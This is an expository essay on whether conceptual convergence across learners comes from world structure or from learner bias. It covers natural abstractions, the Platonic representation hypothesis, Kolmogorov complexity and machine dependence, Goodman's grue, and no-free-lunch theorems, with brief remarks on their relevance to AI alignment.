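# World structure and learner bias as explanations of why different learners form the same concepts

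## What convergence is and the two explanations offered for it

In the study of learning, convergence means that different learners, whether people, animals or computer programs, make similar predictions or use similar concepts to make them. Researchers have reported many instances but disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to the world, which they think contains regularities simple enough for any competent learner to find. Others attribute it to the learners, which prefer similar explanations, especially simple ones.

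Colour is one example. People see orange as closer to red than to blue, and colour scientists have turned such judgements into a map, the CIELAB colour space, in which distance represents perceived difference. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found that language models, programs that learn to predict words from the surrounding words, place colour words at distances that closely match the human ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reproduced this result and then repeated the test without words. They computed which colours tend to occur together in a set of small photographs, and a layout derived from those statistics alone was roughly the same map.

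Such a map is an abstraction, a summary that keeps some information about a system and discards the rest. It keeps how alike two colours are and drops nearly everything else about surfaces and light. Colour concepts also work as latent variables, which are quantities in a learner's model that the learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Someone who sees a tomato at noon and again at dusk receives different light each time, and explains both by one unobserved property, the tomato's redness. In a language model, the nearest counterpart is the vector, or list of numbers, that the model computes for the word "red".

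Observations alone rarely settle which abstraction a learner will form. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), illustrated this with a calculation in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. A rule that sorts pictures into apples and everything else must classify every possible picture. There are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures of a million bits, and therefore 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. Each labelled picture eliminates half of the remaining rules, so a learner that worked by elimination would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures, whereas a baby needs one or two. The baby must therefore favour some rules over others in advance. Whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the data is its inductive bias. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards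 hypotheses with short descriptions. The baby also relies on world structure, the regularities in what it observes that make the observations compressible and predictable.

Predictive convergence is agreement between learners in the probabilities they give to the same observations. Conceptual convergence is agreement in their internal variables, or at least in variables that translate into one another. Predictive convergence does not guarantee conceptual convergence. Wentworth describes a system that encrypts its inputs, decrypts its outputs, and has what looks like pure noise in the middle. Its behaviour could be optimal, and identical to that of a system with recognisable concepts inside. The agreement in the colour case is conceptual, because a model of text and a table of colour statistics have matching internal arrangements even though they do not make predictions about the same observations.

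### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth has built a general claim about conceptual convergence, the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) he divided it into three claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
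- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

His standard example is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay fixed. Any other information about the balls' exact positions and speeds soon becomes useless for prediction, because chaos magnifies the slightest uncertainty. The three conserved quantities are the ones in the ideal gas law. A sled on a slope is a less exact example. Billions of variables, including the phase of the moon, could conceivably affect its speed, yet an experimenter who controls about a dozen gets a repeatable result.

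Only abstractability is about the world alone, and it could hold in a universe with no minds. Human-compatibility compares the world's summaries with the concepts of one species, and the convergence claim concerns what learners do with those summaries. So the gas and the sled support abstractability but leave the other two claims open. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* drew a similar distinction between a "useful" and a "unique" abstraction hypothesis. Good compact summaries may exist without there being just one set of them. Another commenter gave the example of traditional Pacific navigators, who steer between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Anthropologists who had grown up with charts thought the third island was an emergency refuge, though it may be imaginary, and the navigators found bird's-eye maps just as baffling.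 The two groups have nearly identical brains, yet they navigate the same ocean in different ways.

Wentworth replies to such cases that minds need not all use the same abstractions, provided they draw on a roughly discrete set. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of his programme, illustrates discreteness with a gear. One learner might track the gear's rotation speed and its temperature. Another might track only a weighted sum of the two. Since the weights can vary smoothly, there is a continuous family of such sums, each keeping slightly different information. The hypothesis requires that almost all learners use speed and temperature rather than the sums. It also requires that a general learner can acquire abstractions it lacks, as someone who has never seen snow can learn the concept from a few examples.

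Even abstractability may not be purely a property of the world. In the Topos Institute slides *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth wrote that "we can pick the chunks" of the world so that their summaries are low-dimensional. The claim is purely about the world only if the good chunks exist regardless of who picks them. He said in the AXRP interview that his mathematics did not yet address which learners the convergence claim covers, but his later theorems about natural latents partly answer that question.

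### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Machine-learning researchers came to a related claim from measurements. Several studies had found that stronger image-recognition networks have more similar internal representations than weaker ones do, and a 2021 paper called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all successful models are alike. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the arrival of powerful language models let Phillip Isola, one of Huh's co-authors, ask how far the resemblance went. In the Platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which is what the successful ones have in common.

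Their measure compares which inputs two models treat as similar. A model turns each input into a vector, and two inputs count as more similar when their vectors have a larger inner product. For each input, the researchers list its nearest neighbours under each model, then take the average share that the two lists have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike by this measure. To compare vision with language, the researchers used Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbourhoods of captions matched a vision model's neighbourhoods of images.

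The agreement is far from complete. The cross-modal score rises with ability but reaches only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), performance is linked to similarity only on the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that chance resemblances multiply as models grow. According to the summary in Landau and Keren's *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), correcting for this removed many of the reported effects and left a more modest, local agreement. The conceptual convergence that needs explaining is therefore partial, and it is firmer about which things are near neighbours than about the overall layout.

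Huh and colleagues offer three causes, and they tie each to a part of the procedure that trains a network. Training searches a class of functions *F* for the function *f* that minimises

average of *L*(*f*, *x*) over the data + *R*(*f*),

where *L* is the error on an example *x* and *R* is a penalty, usually on complexity.

One proposed reason for convergence is that learners are trained on many tasks. Fewer representations are good for a hundred tasks than for ten, so each added task or datum shrinks the set of acceptable solutions. People choose the tasks, however, so this pressure does not come from the world alone. Huh and colleagues concede that a system built only to predict protein structures and one built only to follow lanes on a highway might share little. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) provides some controlled evidence that convergence can occur across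 different tasks, as models trained on sets of tasks that did not overlap still developed aligned internal geometries.

A network with larger capacity can express more functions, so its class *F* is more likely to contain the best representation, and two such networks are more likely to converge on it. Capacity is a property of the learner, but the argument assumes that a single best representation exists, and whether one does depends on the data and on the error that training minimises.

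Two networks could agree on every training example and still differ internally, and a network with a billion parameters could fit the data in many unusual ways. According to the simplicity bias hypothesis, networks avoid unusual solutions because they favour simple fits, and bigger networks favour them more strongly. Some of this preference comes from the explicit penalty *R*, but much of it appears without any explicit penalty. The preference is clearly a property of learners. Yet to explain why a simple representation should also represent reality, Huh and colleagues have to assume that the fundamental laws of nature are simple.

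So the list of causes already mixes facts about the world with facts about learners. The one formal result in the paper has the same mixture. Huh and colleagues imagine a world of discrete events, each observable in several ways (as pixels, say, or as words), where every way of observing is one-to-one and loses nothing. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. If the world is smooth enough, the best such learner assigns vectors whose inner product is

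⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [*P*(*a* | *b*) / *P*(*a*)] + constant,

where *P*(*a* | *b*) is the probability of *a* in the neighbourhood of *b*. The logarithm measures how much more often *a* turns up near *b* than its overall frequency would lead one to expect. One-to-one relabelling does not change probabilities, so a learner that receives only images and a learner that receives only text arrive at the same similarities between the same events.

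In this proof, the probabilities come from the world. The learner's objective determines that the statistic to encode is co-occurrence in pairs within a window of a certain length, and the proof covers only learners with that objective. The proof also assumes that the channel between the world and the learner is one-to-one. This assumption fails in practice, since no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

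### Two readings of the same evidence

One explanation is that the world causes the convergence. Landau and Keren attribute a pure form of this view to Huh and colleagues, in which convergence comes from a single underlying reality and owes nothing to the technical properties of the models or their training. That is stronger than the claim in the original paper, which lists capacity and simplicity bias as causes. Landau and Keren also describe a weaker version, in which the models share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations, and they argue that measurements of alignment cannot by themselves support anything stronger.

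The other explanation is that learners form the same concepts because the learners themselves are similar. The post *Abstractions are not Natural* attributes shared abstractions "almost entirely" to similarities between the systems that share them. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that representations learned separately from text, images, sound and brain recordings have a common geometry, but reject the Platonic explanation. The common structure might instead come from the algorithms that produce the representations, from the way human brains process information, or from the conditions of human life on Earth, where all the data originate. Huh and colleagues themselves mention another possible cause, which is that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and keep the designs that suit the available hardware.

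The language models learned from text written by people with colour vision. The photographs also depend on human vision, because cameras record red, green and blue to match the three kinds of cone cell in human eyes. Human perception could therefore be a common source of all three colour maps, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of the world's contribution than it first appears. The world may still have contributed, since the photographs record which surfaces lie next to which.

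Training data do not fit neatly under either explanation. An OpenAI employee quoted on Willison's blog (2024) reported that generative models trained long enough on the same dataset converge to the same point whatever their architecture, and concluded that the dataset determines a model's behaviour. This claim is about predictive convergence, and it seems to count against learner bias as the explanation. But a dataset of human writing records the world as one kind of learner describes it, so it already contains human concepts.

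A third possibility is that each explanation needs the other. Without the baby's bias, even an orderly world leaves 2^(2^1,000,000) rules for recognising apples, and two babies would have no reason to settle on the same one. The bias also needs the order, because a learner in a world without it has no patterns to find. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Wentworth for AXRP, points out that neural networks can memorise random pixels with random labels, though this takes them longer than learning real pictures. Two learners with exactly the same bias might agree even about such noise, but their agreement would not help them predict the next picture's label. For learners to agree and also predict well, their bias must suit the world. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of the other, so the result cannot be divided into a share for each.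 If so, the question "was it the world or the learners?" has no answer as it stands. Narrower questions may still have one, such as whether a given concept would still form if the learner changed in a particular way and the world stayed the same.

Which explanation is right matters a good deal for AI alignment, because people care about trees, cars and other people, which are latent variables in human models of the world, and hardly at all about the positions of particles. If the world alone fixes such concepts, an AI system of unfamiliar design should have them too, and people could hope to find them inside the system and use them to state its goals. *Convergence of abstractions*, a wiki page on this research, describes a plan to point a fairly simple optimiser at a system's own representation of human values, but says the plan is far from sufficient for safety. If the concepts depend on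 biases that today's networks happen to share with people, the agreement might not extend to a system with a different design, and *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) says it might also break down within a single system under strong optimisation. The 2023 review concludes that if AI systems do not share human concepts by default, more of the alignment effort should go into making them use those concepts.

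## Why simplicity depends on the language of description

Both explanations of convergence, world structure and learner bias, rely on a notion of simplicity. The most general measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest description, which depends on the language used. Two learners that use different languages can therefore disagree about which of two hypotheses is simpler. The theory of computation sets a limit on how far they can disagree, but that limit can be very large.

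### The shortest program

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two numbers, each a thousand digits long, one made only of 9s and the other random. The phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" describes the first completely in about 25 characters. "A random thousand-digit number" is about as short, but it fits nearly every thousand-digit number, so it does not identify the second. Identifying the second very probably takes a description nearly as long as the number itself.

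Kolmogorov complexity makes this comparison exact by treating descriptions as computer programs. The programs run on a reference machine, which must be universal, meaning that it can simulate every other computer if the right instructions come first. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits *s* on a universal machine *U* is

*K_U*(*s*) = the length in bits of the shortest program that makes *U* print *s*.

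Now suppose that someone feeds *U* random bits by tossing a coin. A particular program of ten bits comes up with probability 2^(−10), and longer programs are correspondingly rarer. The algorithmic probability of *s* is the chance that *U* prints *s* on such input:

*P_U*(*s*) = the sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all programs *p* that make *U* print *s*.

No program may be the beginning of a longer one, because otherwise the sum can be infinite. Up to a constant factor, *P_U*(*s*) equals 2^(−*K_U*(*s*)). In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory, proposed using these probabilities for prediction. A learner that uses them has a simplicity bias in an exact sense, because each extra bit in the description of a hypothesis halves its initial weight.

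For any given machine, few strings are simple. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves this by counting. There are fewer than 2^(*n*−*c*) programs shorter than *n*−*c* bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 2^*c* strings of *n* bits has a program more than *c* bits shorter than the string. When *c* is ten, that is fewer than one string in a thousand.

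### The invariance theorem

Changing the machine changes the complexities, but only within a limit. Let *U* and *V* be two universal machines. Because *U* can simulate *V*, some string *x* works as an interpreter: when *U* receives *x* followed by any program for *V*, it prints what *V* would have printed. Take the shortest such *x* and call its length the cost of emulating *V* on *U*. Now take the shortest program for *s* on *V* and put *x* in front of it. The result is a program for *s* on *U*, and the shortest program for *s* on *U* cannot be longer than that. Hence

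*K_U*(*s*) ≤ *K_V*(*s*) + (cost of emulating *V* on *U*).

The same argument with the machines exchanged gives the opposite bound. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the length of the longer emulator program, and neither emulator's length depends on *s*. Bédard illustrates this result, the invariance theorem, with LISP and Python, where the lengths of the shortest programs for a string in each language differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string.

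The proof assumes that *U* can run programs for *V* unaltered once it has the interpreter. Bédard describes a universal machine that breaks this assumption because it accepts a program only as a row of 1s, with the number of 1s encoding the program. A 20-bit program would then need over a million 1s. The difference grows with the length of the program, so no constant can bound it. The theorem holds for machines that do not lengthen one another's programs in this way.

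### A universal machine that finds noise simple

The constant depends on the pair of machines but not on the string, and it can be arbitrarily large. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* illustrates this with a string *s* produced by a million tosses of a fair coin. On an ordinary universal machine, *U*_nice, there is almost certainly no short program for *s*, so its algorithmic probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). A modified machine, *U*_bad, prints *s* if its input is 0. If its input begins with 1, it drops the 1 and processes the rest as *U*_nice would.

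*U*_bad is universal, since one extra bit of input lets it do everything that *U*_nice does. Coin flips produce the input 0 half the time, so the probability of *s* on *U*_bad is more than 1/2, and the complexity of *s* falls from about a million bits to one. Every other string has exactly half its former probability, so their proportions to one another are unchanged. A learner that used *U*_bad would have an ordinary simplicity bias, except that it would expect *s*, a million bits of noise, before anything else.

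The invariance theorem still holds. Emulating *U*_nice on *U*_bad takes one bit, but emulating *U*_bad on *U*_nice takes about a million, because the interpreter has to contain *s*. The theorem's constant is just large enough to cover the difference in the complexity of *s* between the two machines. Nobody would choose *U*_bad as a reference machine, but the theory includes no criterion for preferring one universal machine to another.

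### The search for a natural machine

Müller looked for such grounds in how easily machines emulate one another. He reasoned that an unnatural machine should be hard to emulate, as *U*_bad is. If so, one could weight each universal machine by how easily other machines emulate it, and define the probability of a string as the weighted average of its probabilities on all machines.

To find the weights, Müller used a random process that moves from machine to machine. After a machine reads one bit, it treats the rest of its input as some machine, possibly a different one, would treat it from the start, so each bit leads to a machine. Müller allowed only moves to universal machines. If both 0 and 1 lead to one, a coin toss decides between them, and if only one bit does, the process follows that bit. From *U*_bad the process always goes straight to *U*_nice, because 0 leads to a machine that isn't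 universal. Any route back takes about a million steps.

A Markov process is one whose next step depends only on its present position. In some Markov processes, the probability of being in each position approaches a fixed value as the number of steps grows, wherever the process starts. These values are called the stationary distribution, and Müller wanted to use them as his weights.

The process never settles when it runs over the set of all universal machines. Müller proves this by constructing a sequence of universal machines *M*₁, *M*₂, *M*₃ and so on, in which *M_i* reads *i* bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the sequence. The chance of leaving the sequence is 1/2 at *M*₁, 1/4 at *M*₂, 1/8 at *M*₃ and so on, so a process that starts at *M*₁ has a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.289,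 of never leaving. Since every universal machine can reach every other, the long-run probability of each single machine is then zero, and there are no weights to use. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

Müller also has an argument that would hold even if a better definition excluded the virus. A computable rule can exchange strings one for one, for example by turning every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. Applying such a rule to everything a machine prints gives another machine, a renamed version of the first. If one machine emulates another after a given input, its renamed version emulates the other's renamed version after the same input. Renaming therefore doesn't change which inputs are needed for emulation, so a measure based on those inputs must give a string and its new name the same probability.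 But different rules can turn any string into infinitely many others, and if all of these had the same probability, the total would exceed 1 unless each probability were zero.

A physicist who wants to know the complexity of the exact state of a gas in a box faces this renaming problem, because she must first write the state down as a string. She may list the particles' positions before their velocities or the velocities before the positions, in any number format. A computable rule translates any of these encodings into any other, yet they give the same gas different complexities. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, including attempts unlike his own. His theorems cover only the emulation process, so they do not prove this wider conclusion. His argument for it is still strong, because anyone who wants to measure an object's complexity must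 first decide which string stands for it, and the mathematics of computation does not determine that choice.

Müller obtains weights by restricting the set of machines. He picks a string *u* and a universal machine *U*, and admits only machines that reset and behave like *U* whenever *u* appears in their input. Random input eventually produces *u*, so the process keeps returning to *U* and has a stationary distribution. The weights then do not depend on the starting machine, and the strings get their probabilities from the set as a whole. This also removes some quirks of single machines. If a set with a stationary distribution contains the bit-flipped version of each of its machines, then 10111 and 01000 have the same probability, whereas any one machine might favour either. But the probabilities still depend on Müller's choice of *u* and *U*. Every set that works has a renamed version that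 works equally well, so none can be singled out as the natural one.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made the same point about words in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). For some future time *t*, an object is "grue" if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two generalisations disagree about emeralds that nobody examines before *t*.

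A word may need a date in its definition in one language but not in another. Goodman used this to answer the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition includes a date. He added the word "bleen", which means blue if examined before *t*, and otherwise green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen".

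*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) applies the example to universal machines. On a "natural" machine, a string of zeros is simpler than a string of zeros followed by ones, and on a "gruesome" machine the reverse is true. Without a reason to prefer the natural machine, algorithmic probability gives no reason to expect another zero after a run of zeros. The gruesome machine is an ordinary machine with every output bit flipped after a certain position. It is far closer to the ordinary machine than *U*_bad is. Translating between them requires only a short instruction to flip and the position where flipping starts, which takes about 20 bits to state if it is near the millionth place.

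Goodman's own solution was entrenchment, the rule that people should extend to new cases the predicates that they and their predecessors have most often extended successfully. "Green" has a long record of such use, and "grue" has none. Because the rule depends on the history of one community of speakers, it can explain why two people agree about emeralds but gives no reason to expect a learner without that history to agree with them.

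Two later philosophers tried to base the choice on something less local. In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine argued that creatures are born with standards of similarity, and that natural selection has favoured those whose standards lead to true predictions. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis held that some properties are natural whatever anyone thinks about them, and that other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of these. He needed the idea for his theory of scientific laws, which says that the laws are the statements that best combine simplicity with information about the world. Someone could invent a predicate *F* that is true of everything in worlds where some complicated theory holds and of nothing in any other world, and then state the whole theory as "everything is *F*", much as *U*_bad encodes a million bits as a 0.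 Lewis ruled this out by requiring that the basic words of the language name natural properties.

In effect, Lewis chooses a reference machine and holds that the world determines which one is right. If he is correct, "simple" has a meaning that does not depend on the learner. He thought that physicists are listing the natural properties when they list fundamental quantities such as mass and charge. But physicists also have to choose the words in which they write their theories, and two theories that differ only in their vocabulary fit every experiment equally well, so experiments alone cannot show which one uses the natural words. Quine's account is easier to test, but it makes natural kinds relative to creatures with a certain evolutionary past.

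Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, instead gives up the search for one correct machine. He keeps the whole set of algorithmic probabilities, one for each universal machine, and counts as predictions only what holds for all of them. Any renaming that preserves the order in which the bits arrive leaves the set unchanged, much as physical laws stay the same under a change of coordinates. As a result, the theory no longer gives a definite probability for the next bit, only long-run claims, such as that a computable regularity which has held for long enough will very probably continue. Müller compares a plain rule with a grue-like one and says that the plain rule becomes established sooner because its description is shorter. That is true on the machines most people would pick, but on a gruesome machine the grue-like rule has the shorter description.

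### When the constant matters

A fixed constant is usually said to stop mattering once there is enough data, and for rankings of complexity this holds when the complexities differ by enough. Moving from one machine to another can shrink the difference in complexity between two strings by at most the combined length of the two interpreters that let each machine run the other's programs. If each interpreter takes 10,000 bits, both machines rank a million random bits as more complex than a million zeros, because the difference is nearly a million bits. But they could easily rank two rival hypotheses with descriptions of 300 and 340 bits in opposite orders. Concepts and scientific laws often have short descriptions, even where the data behind them run to billions of bits. *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators* (2013) reports that the choice of machine greatly affects how efficiently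 a program learns, and that it still matters when the hypotheses are simple.

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. This is true of the predictions of any two fixed machines, because Solomonoff proved that both will eventually predict any computable process about equally well. But for *U*_bad, a million bits is a short sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter also say that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, some universal machine predicts that continuation. So how much data is enough depends on which machines one considers.

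More data overcomes the constant only if the hypotheses make different predictions about that data. A million green emeralds examined before *t* fit "green" and "grue" equally well, so a preference worth 20 bits decides between them until *t*, after which a few emeralds settle the matter. Some hypotheses never make different predictions. In the gear example, a learner that tracked two different weighted sums of the speed and the temperature could recover both quantities, so it would predict exactly as well as a learner that tracked them directly. Their concepts would have converged only in the loose sense that one set translates into the other. The two pairs differ in simplicity by only a few bits, and a change of machine can easily reverse a difference that small.

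The constant can also cause lasting errors in a learner that chooses actions. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, predicts with algorithmic probability and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), nothing like the invariance theorem can hold for AIXI, and a bad choice of machine can have drastic consequences. A passive learner eventually sees the observations that correct it, but an agent that starts out convinced that some action is disastrous may never try it and so never find out it was wrong.

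### Can one encoding be defended as natural?

If the constant cannot always be ignored, the remaining option is to defend a particular machine. Rathmanner and Hutter propose assembly language, the elementary instructions that a processor carries out. Suppose someone invents a programming language in which the single letter *j* stands for a long, complicated string. In that language, "print *j*" is a very short description of the string. But the program has to be translated into assembly code before it can run, and that code contains the string in full, so the description is no shorter when measured in assembly.

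This deals with cheating in software, but someone who controlled the hardware could still etch the string into a processor's permanent memory, and a short instruction would then print it. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that a natural encoding may seem easier to agree on than a natural machine, but say that "the core problem remains". Another proposal is to accept only machines that a short interpreter can simulate on some standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* objects that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) offers tools for checking whether supposedly natural models of computation agree on the relative complexities of strings. Such agreement would be useful to know about, but the models compared would be ones that people had already picked out as natural.

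*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) considers using the physical universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message would then be the volume of the smallest physical device that can compute it. This would remove the human choice of machine, although the paper notes difficulties with the definition. The claim that the universe is simple would also become nearly empty, because the universe would be its own measure of simplicity.

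Rathmanner and Hutter's most practical suggestion is to put prior knowledge before the data. If a learner first reads everything science has established and then the new observations, the combined sequence is long, so the choice of machine should make little difference to its predictions. This will often work, and it resembles training a language model on a large library. But when learners agree for this reason, their agreement is partly due to having read the same material.

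### What "the world is simple" can mean

The claim that the world is simple has a definite meaning once the describer is specified. If the describer is a universal machine *U*, fixed before the data arrive, the claim means that some program much shorter than *n* bits makes *U* output *n* bits of observations. This could easily have been false, since by Bédard's count very few strings can be shortened by much on any one machine. Fixing *U* before the data arrive matters because it rules out, except by luck, a machine like *U*_bad, which nobody could have deliberately built without already having *s*.

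If *U* prints the observations from a program of *k* bits, then any machine that can emulate *U* with a *c*-bit program can print them from *k* + *c* bits. As long as *k* + *c* is far below *n*, the observations are simple for that machine too. But the shortest program can still differ between machines, and so can the latent variables in the simplest hypothesis.

The world has helped shape the language in which people describe it. If Quine is right, natural selection fitted people's standards of similarity to the world, so the world seems simple to them partly because their standards came from it. Similarly, Huh and colleagues assume that nature's fundamental laws are simple, which means that the laws are short in the mathematics physicists use. Physicists adopted or invented much of that mathematics to state such laws. Another learner would also find the laws short if it could express that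 mathematics briefly in its own terms, which depends on how the learner is built.

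## What data can settle without a shared bias

Two learners that measure simplicity in different languages start with different preferences among hypotheses. They may still come to agree if they observe the same things for long enough, because observations can outweigh these preferences. Mathematicians have found exact conditions under which the learners' predictions will agree, but their internal concepts can differ even after unlimited observations.

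### Counting the possible worlds

A learner that fits everything it has observed still has to guess about the rest. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2^8 = 256 ways to label them. Suppose a learner has tasted six kinds. Only four of the 256 labellings fit what it knows, one for each way of labelling the other two kinds. Whatever it predicts for those two, one of the four labellings makes both predictions right, two make one right, and one makes both wrong. Averaged over the four labellings, it is right half the time.

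The count does not depend on how the learner chose its predictions or on what the six bowls tasted like. It therefore applies to every learner. David Wolpert proved the general version in the 1990s, and computer scientists call it a no-free-lunch theorem. If each case has two possible labels and every labelling counts equally, then for any learner

average error on unseen cases = 1/2.

Cross-validation is the standard practice of testing several methods on data held back from training and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that over all possible problems, a scientist who keeps the worst method wins as often as one who keeps the best, if each win is weighted by its size.

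The theorem is about accuracy, but the count also applies to agreement. Four learners could all fit the six tasted bowls perfectly and each make a different pair of predictions about the other two. If they all make the same pair, they must share a preference, as two babies who agree about apples do.

The theorem's practical importance depends on the assumption that every labelling is equally likely. Under that assumption, each untasted bowl is like a fresh coin toss, so tasting other bowls gives no information about it. R. Bharat Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that this amounts to assuming a universe in which learning is impossible. Wolpert had answered such objections by saying that anyone who thinks the real distribution favours their learner should show it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he needs to justify the uniform distribution, and also the idea that some distribution generates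 the world's learning problems at all. In his 2020 chapter, Wolpert says the uniform distribution is a tool for proving things about other distributions, not something he believes in. He still insists that showing the world to be non-uniform is not enough, since a non-uniform world might favour either the sensible scientist or the perverse one.

His formula for this is short. Let *P*(*f*) be the probability that the world poses problem *f*, and let *D*(*f*) be the learner's average score on it. Then

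expected score = the sum of *P*(*f*) × *D*(*f*) over all problems *f*.

*P* describes only the world, and *D* describes only the learner. A learner does well if it scores highly on the problems that are common in the world.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker claim that requires no probabilities over worlds. For every learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. Take any learner and pick the labelling that contradicts all its predictions about untasted bowls. A rival that always guesses that labelling will be perfect there. So a learner can't do without a bias, and any bias that helps in some worlds hurts in others. They add that many standard methods use a set of candidate hypotheses supplied by the user as well as data, and that one can justify such a method relative to that set. Two users who supply the same set have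 chosen the same bias.

### Labels that compress

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a version of the no free lunch theorem that explains why random labels are unlearnable: they can't be compressed. Their argument starts from the fact that a good classifier can be used to compress labels. Suppose two people have the same set of photographs and one wants to send the other the labels. She can send the classifier, followed by corrections. With a standard code, correcting a label to which the classifier gave probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so confident right answers need almost none. The average of ln(1/*p*) over the data is the classifier's cross-entropy, CE. The whole message for *n* labels is therefore about *n* × CE / ln 2 bits of corrections, plus the length of the classifier.

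Random labels, however, almost never have a description much shorter than themselves, by the same counting argument that Bédard applies to strings. The corrections must therefore stay long unless the classifier is long. For *n* random labels from *C* classes, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier *p* satisfies

CE(*p*) ≥ ln *C* − (ln 2 / *n*) × [*K*(*p*) + 2 log₂ *K*(*p*) + log₂(1/δ) + *c*],

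where *K*(*p*) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier, *c* is a small constant that depends on the programming language, and ln *C* is the cross-entropy of pure guessing. Take a million random yes-or-no labels and a classifier that fits into 100,000 bits. With δ at one in a thousand, the bracket comes to slightly more than 100,000, so the classifier can get at most about a tenth below the cross-entropy of guessing. A perfect fit would take about a million bits, which is as long as the list of labels. Wolpert's theorem concerns cases the learner has not seen, whereas this one limits how well a short classifier can fit even the labels in front of it.

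If a short classifier fits a set of labels well, the labels were almost certainly not random. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on tables of records and on two standard collections of small photographs, then compressed the networks. A compressed network and the corrections for its errors together usually took far fewer bits than the raw labels. They also tested the inputs with an ordinary file compressor, which reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after they shuffled it. With differences this large, the choice of reference machine hardly matters.

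Their evidence about learners comes from some deliberately bad matches between network and data. A convolutional network is a design for photographs, and it assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together. Goldblum and colleagues gave such a network tables about advertising clicks and airline delays, with each column of the table as one pixel, so that neighbouring pixels had nothing special to do with each other. It predicted well on new rows anyway. They could account for this almost entirely with a bound that depends only on how briefly one can describe the trained network. With probability 1 − δ, its error on new cases exceeds its error on the training cases by at most

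√[(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*],

where *K* is the length of the description in bits. A network that fits into 1,000 bits and has seen 100,000 examples would lose at most about six percentage points, with δ again at one in a thousand.

Language models showed a similar preference. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, and measured the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigned to them. The probability fell exponentially as the formula grew longer, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human text, so the researchers also tested untrained copies of GPT-2, a smaller predecessor, with random weights. They had these copies generate sequences of ten binary symbols and scored each sequence by the length of its repeating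 block. Sequences with short blocks appeared far more often than they would from coin tosses, and training strengthened the tendency.

The untrained models are the best evidence here for a bias built into the learner's design, although repetition is a crude kind of simplicity. The evidence about the world is weaker than it looks, because people assemble datasets where they expect to find something learnable, and the study's compressible datasets were selected this way. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how to build models. Wolpert answered an earlier argument of this type by saying that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about which problems are likely, and so is consistent with his theorem. The two positions are compatible, because the measurements support an assumption that the theorem shows to be necessary.

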